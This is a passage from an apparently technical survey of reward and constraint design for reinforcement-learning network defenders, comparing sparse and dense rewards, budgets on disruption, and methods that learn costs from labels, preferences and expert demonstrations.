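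| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | 6.29 (5.14–7.44) | 17.78 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if all nodes are compromised | 10.29 (9.10–11.47) | 26.76 |

Against policies trained on the two best rewards, the attacker held less than half as many nodes on average as against policies trained on either dense reward. The gap was small in the smallest network and grew with network size. When the attacker moved first in the 50-node network, all 25 policies trained on each of the two best rewards reached the best possible score, and none of those trained on dense rewards did. The rewards ranked in nearly the same order under a second training method, DQN.

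The mixed order was much harder. In the 50-node network, the attacker held an average of 18 nodes against policies trained on the sparse positive-negative reward, 27 against those trained on the sparse positive reward, and 31 to 32 against those trained on the dense rewards. The best policy from each of the two sparse rewards limited the attacker to 0.94 nodes, so good policies existed, but most training runs did not find them. Bates and colleagues consider this order the most realistic of the three because real attackers do not take turns with the defender.

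Bates and colleagues also checked whether the sparse rewards did well only because they were positive. Subtracting 1 from the sparse positive reward, which makes it 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise, gave similar results in a 10-node network. A dense reward of +1 per clean node did about as well as the other dense rewards. The sign therefore doesn't explain the difference between sparse and dense rewards. In a further test, however, agents trained badly with some shifted rewards until the researchers changed how PPO updates its networks.

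The reward is sparse, meaning zero at most steps, only while the defender is doing badly. A defender that keeps the network clean earns +1 at almost every step. This helps to explain why learning was not slow. Each episode starts with a clean network, so the learner receives the reward early and only has to learn how to keep earning it.

A goal-based reward needs a goal that the learner can reach fairly often. In one setting of the 2025 study, the defender moved first and had no decoys, so a step could end with a clean network only if the attacker happened to do nothing, which it did 10% of the time. In the larger networks, the dense reward then left fewer compromised nodes than the sparse positive one, with 1.76 against 3.91 in the 10-node network and 8.30 against 12.68 in the 50-node network.

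The ground-truth score also leaves out disruption. When the attacker moved first, the policies trained on the two best rewards restored a node at all 100 steps of each episode. The attacker still took a node in 90% of steps but lost it before the step ended. This is the best possible result by the ground-truth score, and it earned the maximum of 100 under the sparse positive reward. In a company, it could mean wiping a machine at every opportunity, much like the policy of isolating every host in the running example.

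### A closer result in MiniCAGE

Bates and colleagues repeated the comparison in MiniCAGE, a faster version of the CAGE 2 gym with 13 hosts, three subnets and 145 possible actions. The attacker knows part of the layout and heads straight for the operational server. The defender cannot completely remove the attacker from the network, so the sparse positive reward gives +1 when no further node is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet. The default reward uses penalties from −0.1 to −10.

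| | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Default (dense) | Sparse negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth score | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 2.77 |
| Score in the worst 5% of results | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 | 3.64 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 | 4.93 |
| Times the intruder gained high-level access to enterprise servers | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 | 2.25 |
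| Restores per 100 steps | 66 | 75 | 86 | 29 |

The sparse positive reward has the best average, but it beats the default by only 0.12. The evidence for a difference is modest, since the 95% intervals (1.24–1.34 and 1.31–1.51) overlap slightly and the gap is about twice its standard error.

On the other measures, each reward has a serious weakness. Policies trained on the default reward did better in the worst 5% of results and disrupted the operational server about a ninth as often, but they repeatedly gave up the enterprise servers to protect the operational one. Policies trained on the sparse positive reward kept the intruder mostly on user hosts, where it could do less damage. These policies also used fewer restores, even though their reward did not penalise restoring, but they still restored a host in two-thirds of steps.

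Bates and colleagues prefer the second kind of defence and argue that sacrificing enterprise servers would be untenable in practice, though a factory owner might disagree. Over 100 steps, the sparse positive reward leads to about 12 fewer host-steps of compromise than the default (a host-step is one host compromised for one step), but 0.25 more disruptions. If we treat all hosts alike and ignore everything else, the default is better when a disruption does more harm than 48 host-steps of compromise. A designer can use a sparse reward without stating an exchange rate between disruption and compromise, but still needs one to choose between the resulting policies.

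The ranking also depends on whether the mean or the median is used. When policies were scored by the default reward, those trained on the sparse positive reward had a worse mean than those trained on the default reward (−1.37 per step against −0.99) but a better median (−0.97 against −1.09). Bates and colleagues attribute the worse mean to a higher chance of disrupting the operational server, which carries a penalty of 10. They suggest that the learner may not have explored enough and that better settings might help. The results for the sparse positive-negative reward are a reason for caution about this explanation. That reward subtracts 1 for every disruption, yet policies trained on it had nine times as many disruptions as those trained on the sparse positive reward, which has no such penalty.

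### Why a reward for defeat fades

The sparse negative reward did worst in both gyms. In Yawning Titan, it gives −1 when the attacker holds every node and 0 otherwise. An untrained defender may lose the whole network often enough to learn something. Once it can usually save one node, nearly every step scores 0, whether it holds 49 nodes or one. When the attacker moved first, policies trained on this reward had an average return of 0.0, the highest possible, while the attacker held 9.3 nodes on average.

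When Bates and colleagues measured how much performance fluctuated during training, the sparse negative reward had some of the smallest fluctuations. A learner that has stopped receiving useful feedback will produce a smooth curve, so smoothness isn't evidence of a good policy.

A company that trains its defender only on major breaches would have the same difficulty. As breaches become rarer, the defender has less to learn from, even if the company detects every one. In contrast, the defender receives a reward for a clean network more often as it improves. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend sparse rewards tied to the goal, but advise against those that depend only on the bad outcome.

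### Nobody can confirm that a live network is clean

A simulator can check whether any node is compromised, which a company cannot do. The ground-truth score and the best rewards in these experiments both depend on this information. Bates and colleagues state that it would be unavailable in a live network, and they recommend the score only for training and evaluation.

A company that rewarded days without alerts instead would often reward the learner while the network was compromised. Suppose it has 50 independent hosts with the same rates of compromise and alerts as in the running example. About half of all days would have no alerts, and the network would be clean on only 44% of those days. The learner could also increase its reward by turning off detectors.

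When the reward is rarely observed, the usual approach is to train the policy in a simulator and then use it without further learning. A trained policy needs observations to choose its actions, but doesn't need a reward. This approach depends on the simulator being accurate. If the simulated intruder behaves differently from a real one, or the simulated alerts are more reliable than real alerts, the policy may be well adapted to the simulated network but not to the company's real one, and the company's own records may not reveal this.

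### From the simulator to real machines

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues trained defenders in a simulator and tested how well they transferred to a cyber range. A cyber range is a network of real operating systems on virtual machines, which is slower than a simulator but much closer to a working network. The Swedish Defence Research Agency ran this one, which had 37 machines. An automated attacker attacked the network for two hours at a time while simulated employees sent emails, opened files and logged in to other computers.

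The defenders could shut a machine down or cut it off from the other subnets. Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. For each step that an intruder controlled a machine, the defenders lost points equal to the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings. They lost points equal to its availability rating for shutting it down, and half as many for cutting it off. After each episode, Nyberg and colleagues calculated the true losses from the attacker's log, which a real company would not have.

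They compared two learned policies with a fixed rule that responded to every alert, and with doing nothing. One learned policy trained on perfect observations. The other trained with a 1% rate of false reports and a 1% rate of missed ones. Five people with experience of log analysis also tried the task. The "guided" attacker followed the quickest route to a payroll server, and the "exploratory" one chose its targets more randomly. These are the average costs with simulated employees present:

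| Defender | Exploratory attacker: damage + disruption | Total | Guided attacker: damage + disruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,875 + 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 + 0 | 2,883 |
| Respond to every alert | 2,050 + 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 + 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Learned, perfect observations | 1,815 + 12,456 | 14,270 | 1,435 + 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Learned, with false and missed reports | 3,032 + 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 + 4,157 | 5,812 |
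| People | 1,806 + 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 + 815 | 2,956 |

The policy trained on perfect observations was very good at stopping the intruder but had the highest total cost. Every report of an attack in its simulator was true, so waiting before responding had no benefit. On the range, ordinary work triggered false alerts at an average rate of 3.3% per step for each listed type of attack step, about twice the rate without employees, and the policy kept shutting down healthy machines. Training with a small rate of observation errors reduced the total cost by about 40% against the exploratory attacker and by more than half against the guided one.

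The simulator should calculate the reward from the true outcome but give the learner observations as unreliable as those it will have later. Even then, the improved policy cost twice as much as doing nothing against the guided attacker, which reached few valuable machines. By the costs in the table, this policy would become the better choice only if damage counted about 3.4 times as much, or 1.25 times as much without simulated employees. People did best against the exploratory attacker and about as well as doing nothing against the guided one, mainly because they recognised false alerts. Only two or three people faced each attacker, so their averages are rough.

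Nyberg and colleagues also recorded what went wrong during the tests. An early version of the command that cut a machine off also blocked its messages to the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what happened on it. If the policy had still been learning from reported losses, this fault would have made isolation look extremely effective. Another time, the attacker was faulty, and Nyberg and colleagues credited the defenders with its poor results until they compared the defenders with doing nothing. The defenders also assumed that every command worked, although some never ran.

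The range still differed from a company's network in important ways. Nyberg and colleagues did not estimate how often the system missed an attack step, and a technical error made it miss every step of one kind. The machine where the attacker started was also accidentally left unmonitored. The attacker was an automated tool with two settings, and it did not adapt to the defender.

### Putting a budget on disruption

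The cyber-range results suggest limiting disruption directly instead of relying on a penalty to discourage it. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, did this in CAGE Challenge 4, a larger gym in which five defending programs share a network of nine subnets. Each program sees only part of the network, and an episode lasts 500 steps. Silva gave the team three budgets per episode:

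- at most 50 restores, as a measure of downtime;
- at most 10 restores without any visible sign of an attack, as a measure of false alarms;
- at most 20 changes to the firewall.

Every learner without these budgets exceeded the limit on restores in every episode, with averages from 311 to 430. Silva then added the Lagrangian penalty described earlier for each budget, and a rule that blocks any action whose budget has run out. For one type of learner, this reduced the average from 355.4 restores to 15.5, and the share of episodes over the limit from 100% to 0.3%. A more elaborate version, which also estimates how an attack might spread, averaged 48.2 restores and exceeded the limit in 13.8% of episodes. Its average was much closer to the limit, so ordinary variation between episodes pushed it over more often.

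The constrained method works well here partly because the limits apply to things the defender causes itself and can count perfectly, even in a live network. A limit on intrusions would not have this advantage. A defender that never acted would stay within all three of Silva's limits, so a low number of restores must be weighed against the damage from intruders. Silva therefore counts an episode as acceptable only if the defenders both stay within the limits and contain the intrusion.

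The measure of false alarms is less reliable than the other two. It counts a restore as a mistake if the defender sees no sign of an attack, even if the host is compromised. In the running example, 160 of the 200 compromised hosts raise no alert, and restoring any of them would count against the false-alarm budget. The budget could therefore discourage the defender from acting on a correct suspicion. A company could instead examine a sample of the restored hosts to see how many were clean.

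Silva tested the method only in the simulator and describes the three limits as test values that a real organisation would replace with its own. He reports that in the original CAGE 4 competition, the best hand-written defence averaged −113 and the best learned defence averaged −193. The hand-written defences were more selective about when to restore a host and which traffic to block.

### Automatic success checks

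Some security programs use language models instead of policies trained from scratch in a gym. Developers can train these models with reinforcement learning if a program can check the result. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a security-testing task, using disposable practice machines. A hidden random value on each machine let the checker confirm whether the model had completed the task, and the basic reward was +1 for success and −1 for failure.

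The reward here is also sparse, but the simulator is designed to show the true outcome. The model first learned from examples of successful attempts, which gave it a success rate of 79.2% on 12 test scenarios. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 93.3%. The examples mattered because a model that never succeeds gets the same reward for every attempt, so it has nothing to learn from.

Normann and colleagues point out that when only the final result is checked, a slow, wasteful success gets the same reward as an efficient one. They added a bonus for successful attempts that used less computing time, and this produced the most reliable version. They tested each added reward term separately because a badly chosen one can change which behaviour gets the most reward. A bonus for fewer rounds of conversation, for instance, could encourage the model to run many commands in each round.

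The same gap matters more when the machine is not disposable. An attempt that succeeds but stops an unrelated service or makes a setting less secure would still pass the check. To train a model to avoid these harms, the developer has to list them and build a check for each one.

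## Learning from labels, preferences and demonstrations

A designer who cannot put a number on every harm may still know people who recognise harm when they see it. An experienced analyst can often tell that a response to an incident was reckless, or that one response was better than another, without being able to give the cost of each step. Several methods turn such judgements into a limit on the policy. They differ in how much work the expert does and in what the learner must already have:

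| The expert supplies | The learner also needs | The expert's time is affordable when |
|---|---|---|
| A safe/unsafe label for each short segment of a run | The reward at each step and the cost budget | A replay makes harm obvious within seconds |
| One safe/unsafe label for a whole run | The reward at each step | Somebody already writes a verdict on each incident |
| A choice between two runs, and a safety label for each | The reward at each step, or nothing more, depending on the method | The company has recordings and needs a few thousand judgements |
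| Demonstrations of the task done safely | The reward at each step | Experts do the work anyway and the logs capture it |

These methods could still be used for security, even though they need a visible reward. In the running example, the reward could be the visible disruption from isolating hosts, and the methods would have to learn the hidden cost, which is the damage from intruders.

### One verdict on a whole run

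*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proposes Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). An evaluator, either a person or a program, looks at a whole run, which the method then cuts into segments. The evaluator marks a segment unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. Chirra and colleagues chose this strict rule because people give less consistent answers when they must decide how many unsafe steps are too many.

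A segment is safe only if all its steps are safe, so the obvious model multiplies the steps' probabilities. In long segments the product becomes too small to train on. For example, a hundred steps that are each 95% likely to be safe give a probability of 0.6%. RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. The best-fitting estimate for a step is

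$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often the step appears in segments with each label. RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if the estimate is below one half and a cost of 0 otherwise. It then trains the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, using a budget that the designer must supply.

RLSF assigns a cost to some harmless steps by mistake. Suppose a login to the payroll server appears in 20 safe segments and 30 unsafe ones, because intruders log in there too. The estimate is 20/50, or 0.4, so RLSF counts every payroll login as harmful. Shorter segments reduce this error but require more labels. The error always overstates the cost. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the budget on the learned costs is also within it on the true costs, assuming that an unsafe step always produces an unsafe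 label.

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, remove the need for a known budget. Their method, TraCeS, learns from one label per run, which is "safe" if the run's total cost stayed within the budget. The learner has no access to the costs, the budget or even the number of separate limits. It works out which steps were to blame by splitting the probability that the run was safe into one factor per step:

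$$P(\text{safe}) = f_1 f_2 \cdots f_T, \qquad f_t = \frac{P(\text{safe up to step } t)}{P(\text{safe up to step } t-1)}$$

Suppose the three steps of a run have factors 0.99, 0.60 and 0.98. The probability that the run is still safe is 0.99 after the first step, 0.59 after the second and 0.58 after the third. Nearly all of the drop occurs at the second step, so that step is to blame.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Here the logarithms are −0.01, −0.51 and −0.02, and they add up to −0.54, of which the second step accounts for 94%. They behave like costs with the sign reversed, so a standard constrained method can use them. If at least 90% of runs should be safe, the limit is

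$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \log f_t\right] \ge \log 0.9$$

A limit on the average logarithm is stricter than one on the average probability. Suppose 5% of runs have only a 1% chance of being safe and the rest are certain to be safe. The average probability is 95%, above the required 90%, but the average logarithm is −0.23, below the limit of −0.11. The discount factor $\gamma$ loosens the limit because it shrinks the penalty for late steps, so the formula no longer guarantees a 90% chance of safety in long runs.

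Each factor is at most 1, so nothing a learner does later can make an unsafe run safe again. Low and Kumar argue that this is true of most safety-critical settings, and it is certainly true of stolen data. Each factor also depends on a running summary of everything that has happened so far, which the policy receives too. This would help with patterns such as repeated failed logins.

Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run without exceeding a speed limit. TraCeS kept its average cost below the true budget of 25 in all 12, while PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true costs and the budget, exceeded the budget in five. PPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward. A simpler model that estimated a cost for each step and a single budget was less reliable, with an average cost of 284 in one task. Many combinations of costs and budget fit the same labels,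 since adding the same amount to both leaves the labels unchanged.

RLSF ran on eight of the tasks. It stayed below 25 in seven, but TraCeS earned more reward in six of the eight and used fewer labels in six. TraCeS used between 2,627 and 8,832 labelled runs per task, and its safety model had already learned from an existing data set. At ten minutes per run, labelling them would take an analyst between 11 and 37 weeks of full-time work. Ten minutes is reasonable for a replay, but a forensic examination would take longer.

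TraCeS usually assigned the largest penalties within five steps of the moment when the total cost reached 25, which is when the correct label changes from safe to unsafe. It therefore identifies the step at which the run became unsafe, which may come long after the decision that caused it. In the earlier example of the stolen password, the low factor would fall on the day the ransomware struck, and the learning algorithm would still have to trace the loss back to the password.

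### When the labeller misses the intrusion

In Low and Kumar's experiments, a script compared each run's true cost with the budget, so every label was correct. A security analyst, however, will mark a run as safe if nobody noticed the intrusion in it.

Suppose a random one in five unsafe runs is labelled unsafe and the rest are labelled safe. A well-fitted TraCeS model will then give each unsafe run a 0.8 probability of being safe. If we ignore the discount factor, a policy can satisfy the 90% limit with up to 47% of its runs unsafe, since $0.47 \times \log 0.8$ is about $\log 0.9$.

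The effect on RLSF is worse. If each segment contains at most one harmful step and the evaluator notices one in five harmful steps, a harmful step appears in segments labelled "safe" 80% of the time. RLSF therefore estimates a 0.8 probability that the step is safe and, because this is above one half, gives it a cost of 0. This removes the limit, whereas the same detection rate made it five times as loose in the earlier budget example.

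Real misses depend on where the detector is weak, so they are not random. If analysts in the running example examine only alerts, every quiet host gets a "safe" label, including the 160 compromised ones. A model trained on these labels will learn that quiet hosts are almost certainly safe, and it will carry the detector's blind spots into every decision the policy makes.

Overall accuracy will not reveal the problem. If the analysts correctly clear all the false alarms, only 160 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so the labels are 98.4% accurate even though they miss 80% of the intrusions. Low and Kumar trained their safety model to about 95% accuracy before starting reinforcement learning, but on this network a model that labelled every host safe would reach 98%.

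Both methods save the evaluator's time by choosing which runs to show, but these choices could make the blind spots permanent. RLSF shows only runs with enough unfamiliar states, and TraCeS shows runs where its estimate is uncertain. An intruder who uses a normal account on a quiet laptop may produce neither unfamiliar states nor uncertainty, so the evaluator would not see the run. A designer who uses either method should add the random checks described earlier and train on hosts that somebody has examined.

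### Choosing the better of two runs

People often find it easier to compare two runs than to score one. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost from such comparisons. The expert says which of two runs was better from the point of view of safety, and whether each was safe. The standard way to use the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that people prefer run 1 as

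$$P(\text{run 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_2-C_1)}}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the learned costs of the two runs.

A model can rank runs perfectly and still get their average cost badly wrong. Suppose nine runs have a true cost of 1 and a tenth has a cost of 91, so the average is 10. A model that gets the nine right but gives the tenth a cost of 5 has the right order, but its average is 1.4. A budget limits the average, so a learner using this model could accept a policy far over budget. Li and colleagues argue that this problem is common because one failure tends to lead to others, which makes a few runs extremely costly. Intrusions behave similarly when one foothold lets the intruder spread.

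Their remedy is a "dead zone". The ordinary safety loss sets the threshold at zero and pushes the learned cost of an unsafe run above it. With the dead zone, the loss pushes the cost above a positive value $w$ instead:

$$L = -\log \sigma(C - w) \quad \text{for an unsafe run}$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If the current estimate for an unsafe run is 0.5, the upward pull on it is 0.38 with the ordinary loss and 0.62 with $w = 1$. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone makes high learned costs more common than the ordinary loss does. The proof does not show that the learned costs match the true ones, and a dead zone of $w = 2$ made the policy too cautious in their tests. They also add a term that encourages the learned costs to differ from each other, which gives the policy a clearer signal.

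They tested the method, called PbCRL, on six robot tasks. These are the average returns and true costs in three of them:

| Task (limit on cost) | True costs known | PbCRL | Standard preference model | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20): return, cost | 23.5, 20.7 | 23.4, 18.5 | 24.3, 27.0 | 5.8, 8.2 |
| Push (35): return, cost | 4.8, 36.2 | 3.2, 34.9 | 4.1, 41.9 | 1.1, 20.1 |
| Button (40): return, cost | 9.0, 38.3 | 8.7, 37.5 | 9.0, 50.8 | −2.0, 4.3 |

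PbCRL stayed within the limit in all six tasks, while the standard preference model exceeded it in five. RLSF also stayed within every limit but earned much less reward. Li and colleagues think RLSF overestimated costs, which fits the payroll example above.

PbCRL first trains on stored comparisons, then collects labels on small batches of runs from the new policy. Without the second stage, the average cost rose to 22.7 in Goal and 37.5 in Push, both over the limit. A company that relied only on its archive of past incidents would have the same problem, because the new policy may do things the archive doesn't contain.

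During the second stage, PbCRL also adjusts the width of the dead zone until the share of runs its model predicts to be unsafe matches the share people label unsafe. This is sensible when the labels are correct, and Li and colleagues state that the method assumes error-free feedback. If people miss four in five unsafe runs, a correct prediction will be higher than the labelled share, and the adjustment will reduce the learned costs.

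### Errors passed on by learned rewards and costs

RLSF, TraCeS and PbCRL learn a model of harm and then use it to train a policy, so the model's errors carry over to the policy. Small errors add up over a long run. If the model underestimates harm by 0.01 at each step, the total is too low by 10 after 1,000 steps, which is a large error when the budget is 25.

Searching for a good policy makes this worse because it favours policies whose costs the model underestimates. Suppose ten policies each have a true cost of 30, the budget is 25, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. Each policy has only a 16% chance of appearing to be within budget, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will, and the learner will then pick a policy that exceeds the budget.

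In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) trained a sequence model called the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) once with true rewards and costs and once with rewards and costs learned from feedback. Using the learned rewards and costs raised the average cost by between 43% and 60% in three groups of tasks.

Their own method, PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment), has no reward model or cost model. It trains offline, using only stored runs and no new trials on the real system. For each pair of recorded segments, the expert says which did the task better, ignoring safety, and separately labels each segment as safe or unsafe.

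PreSa first trains a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to imitate all the recorded behaviour. It then scores each segment by how much more likely the new policy $\pi$ is to take the segment's actions than the reference policy:

$$\psi = \sum_t \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Both losses use this score, after multiplying it by a constant that the designer chooses for each. The preference loss is small when the segment that people preferred has the higher score:

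$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma(\psi_{\text{preferred}} - \psi_{\text{other}})$$

The safety loss compares a segment's score with the average score $z$. With $y = 1$ for a safe segment and $y = -1$ for an unsafe one, the policy agrees with the label to the degree

$$p = \sigma\bigl(y(\psi - z)\bigr)$$

and the loss is $1-p$, weighted to allow for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe segments. The policy gets a low safety loss by making safe segments more likely than average and unsafe ones less likely.

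To join the two, PreSa minimises the preference loss subject to the average agreement $p$ reaching a chosen level $\delta$, usually 0.9 or 0.95. The Lagrangian method turns this requirement into a price $\nu$, as it does for a cost budget:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\nu \ge 0}\; L_{\text{pref}} + \nu\,(\delta - \bar{p})$$

For example, suppose a company has recordings of two responses to the same alert on a database server. In the first, the team left the server running, which kept customers happy but let an intruder copy data. In the second, the team isolated the server. An expert prefers the first response for getting the work done, but labels it unsafe and the second safe.

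The reference policy takes each action half the time. A new policy that leaves the server running 80% of the time has an agreement of 0.8 with the preference when both constants are 1. Its agreement with each safety label is one third, far below 0.9, so $\nu$ rises and training moves the policy towards isolating the server. The average agreement reaches 0.9 only when the policy isolates the server about 99% of the time.

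The figure of 0.9 measures agreement with labels on recorded segments, so it does not mean that 90% of future runs will be safe. Gong and colleagues prove that agreement will be similar on new segments if they come from the same source as the old ones, with an error that shrinks as the data set grows. They conclude that a policy that is safe on the data will probably be safe in use. But a new policy produces different segments, and an intruder may change tactics in response.

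### How a method with less information came out ahead

Gong and colleagues report that PreSa outperforms methods that are given the true rewards and costs. They tested it on 38 simulated tasks, with robots in SafetyGym and BulletGym and cars in MetaDrive. A script used the true rewards and costs to generate feedback on 10,000 pairs of segments. The table gives average normalized reward and cost, where a cost of 1 is the limit. The last column gives the number of tasks in which each method's average cost was within the limit.

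| Method | SafetyGym: reward, cost | BulletGym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate only safe runs (uses true costs) | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 | 31 of 38 |
| CDT with true rewards and costs | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 | 21 of 38 |
| CDT with learned rewards and costs | 0.32, 1.70 | 0.59, 1.49 | 0.37, 1.25 | 12 of 38 |
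| PreSa | 0.25, 1.23 | 0.41, 0.81 | 0.32, 0.51 | 31 of 38 |

PreSa is clearly better than learning the rewards and costs first, at least for safety. The evidence that it compares well with methods given the true costs is weaker. PreSa kept to the cost limit in more tasks than CDT, but it earned less reward in every group of tasks. It only tied with simply imitating safe runs, which earned more reward at lower cost in SafetyGym. PreSa's average cost over all 21 SafetyGym tasks is 1.23, which is above the limit, although Gong and colleagues also give a shorter table of selected tasks in which it is 0.78.

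An algorithm that has the true costs may still use them badly and produce an unsafe policy. CDT's average costs of 1.04 and 1.06 suggest that it aims close to the limit and often goes slightly over. PreSa's labels also use a stricter limit than the test does. Gong and colleagues divide the budget among segments in proportion to their length, so a budget of 20 for 1,000 steps becomes 1.28 for a segment of 64 steps. A segment with a cost of 2 is then labelled unsafe even if the rest of the run has no cost. A policy trained on such labels will tend to be more cautious, with lower cost and lower reward, and the results mostly show this pattern. The comparison would be fairer if CDT were also given a stricter budget.

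PreSa does not need all 10,000 pairs. In BulletGym, its average cost was 2.01 with 100 pairs, 1.09 with 500 and 0.84 with 2,000. Preferences between unsafe segments were also useful. When Gong and colleagues removed every pair in which the preferred segment was unsafe, average reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77, so a company should keep its records of badly handled incidents for training.

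They also tested the effect of wrong safety labels by flipping some at random in four tasks. With 30% flipped, the average cost went over the limit in two tasks, reaching 1.49 and 1.41. This is fairly good, but the test is easier than the security problem. Random flips label some harm as safe and some safe behavior as harmful, while a weak detector misses the same kinds of harm every time.

In a smaller experiment, people supplied the feedback for two driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. People also judged the results without knowing which method had produced them, and rated 85% of PreSa's behaviour as safe on average, compared with 63% for CDT with learned rewards and costs. They rated 77% as safe for a third method, which was trained on a single overall preference that combined task and safety. This supports asking about task and safety separately, but each method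 had only ten test runs across three training seeds. The people could also see every collision, whereas an analyst reading logs cannot see every security failure.

### Demonstrations from experts

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints from demonstrations of a task done safely, so it can be used even when experts cannot explain the rules they follow. Suppose a shortcut gives a reward of 10 and a longer route gives 8. A common model of behaviour assumes that the probability of a route is proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$, so an expert with no other concerns would take the shortcut 88% of the time. If the expert takes the longer route in all 40 demonstrations, the shortcut probably breaks a rule.

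The method needs to know the reward, because otherwise the longer route might simply be the better one. With rewards known, it looks for a function $\phi(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, the probability that an action is allowed in a state, and models the probability of a run as

$$P(\text{run}) \propto e^{\text{reward of run}} \prod_t \phi(s_t, a_t)$$

The method alternates between adjusting $\phi$ to make the demonstrations more likely and training a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current limits. If the policy finds a rewarding route that the expert never used, the next adjustment lowers $\phi$ along that route. These methods look for the smallest set of limits that explains the demonstrations, because a rule forbidding everything the expert did not do would also explain them.

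In the running example, a learner that saw only the penalty for isolation would never isolate anything. If analysts isolate every host that raises an alert, the method can infer that leaving such a host running is forbidden. But the analysts leave every host without an alert running, including the 160 that are compromised, so the method will infer that leaving those hosts running is allowed.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, point out that when $\phi$ is multiplied over a whole run, one unfamiliar step can make the entire run look unsafe, so the learner gains nothing by recovering afterwards. A very high reward can also outweigh real doubt about a step. They describe several variants, including one that estimates a range of possible limits (VICRL), one for experts who follow different rules,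 and one that doesn't need known rewards.

Their own method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier instead of inferring the limits. The classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state resembles those in the demonstrations. The learner receives the ordinary task reward in familiar states and a penalty of $\log \phi(s)$ in unfamiliar ones. The penalty is −0.7 when $\phi$ is 0.5 and −4.6 when $\phi$ is 0.01. SafeQIL also finds the demonstrated state closest to the unfamiliar one and discourages any value estimate above that demonstrated state's value. If the demonstrated state is worth 9, an estimate of 12 for the unfamiliar state adds to the training loss, while an estimate of 7 does not. The learner can recover by returning to familiar states, but it has less incentive to seek high rewards in states that no expert visited.

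Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations by a person at a keyboard for each of four robot tasks. They compared SafeQIL with VICRL and with an ordinary learner that ignores safety:

| Task | Human: reward, cost | SafeQIL: reward, cost | VICRL: reward, cost | No safety: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 11.4, 0 | 5.3, 34 | 21.9, 63 | 27.5, 49 |
| Circle | 24.3, 0 | 27.1, 29 | 26.3, 5 | 58.8, 392 |
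| Button | 14.1, 0 | −3.8, 70 | −14.1, 35 | 19.5, 299 |
| Push | 7.5, 0 | −0.6, 57 | −9.1, 56 | 1.5, 245 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost in every task, by 30% to 92% compared with the learner that ignores safety. It still did much worse than the human, who had no violations and earned more reward in three of the four tasks. In Button and Push, SafeQIL's reward was negative, so it had largely stopped doing the task.

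More demonstrations generally worsened results. With eight times as many in the Goal task, SafeQIL's results varied so much that its average cost plus one standard deviation was slightly above that of the learner with no safety mechanism. Nearly all the other methods got worse too. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's habits changed between sessions, so the demonstrations paired similar states with conflicting actions. The habits of several security analysts working in shifts probably differ more than one person's do from week to week.

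A company whose analysts already respond to incidents can easily collect demonstrations, provided that its logs record what the analysts saw as well as what they did. People also did much better than the learned policies in the Swedish cyber range described earlier, so their decisions would be worth copying. However, the robot demonstrations were known to be safe because the simulator recorded unsafe behavior, and a company cannot confirm that its own past responses were safe. An intruder can also force a defender into unfamiliar states, which a robot can avoid by choosing where to go.

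### Replays that show the intruder

The experiments on these five methods mostly involve robot control and driving, with one small test on text from a language model. None uses security analysts or incident records. The results are good evidence that a learner can recover a limit from simple, correct feedback, but they do not show how well analysts could supply such feedback.

Analysts could give more reliable feedback on replays from a cyber gym or a cyber range, because the replay can mark every compromised host. The expert then only has to judge which harm matters more. Choosing between the MiniCAGE policies, for example, meant weighing disruption of the operational server against compromise of other hosts. A factory manager might struggle to put a number on that trade-off but could easily say which of two replayed incidents was worse. If 2,000 pairs were enough, as in BulletGym, and each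 took five minutes, comparing them would take about 170 hours. The judgements would cover only the attacks that the simulator can produce.

Labels from a live network take much longer to collect. The random checks described earlier found 0.8 hidden intrusions a day on average, so a company would need about 125 days to get 100 labelled examples.

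## Using a model of the intrusion and fixed limits in place of the reward

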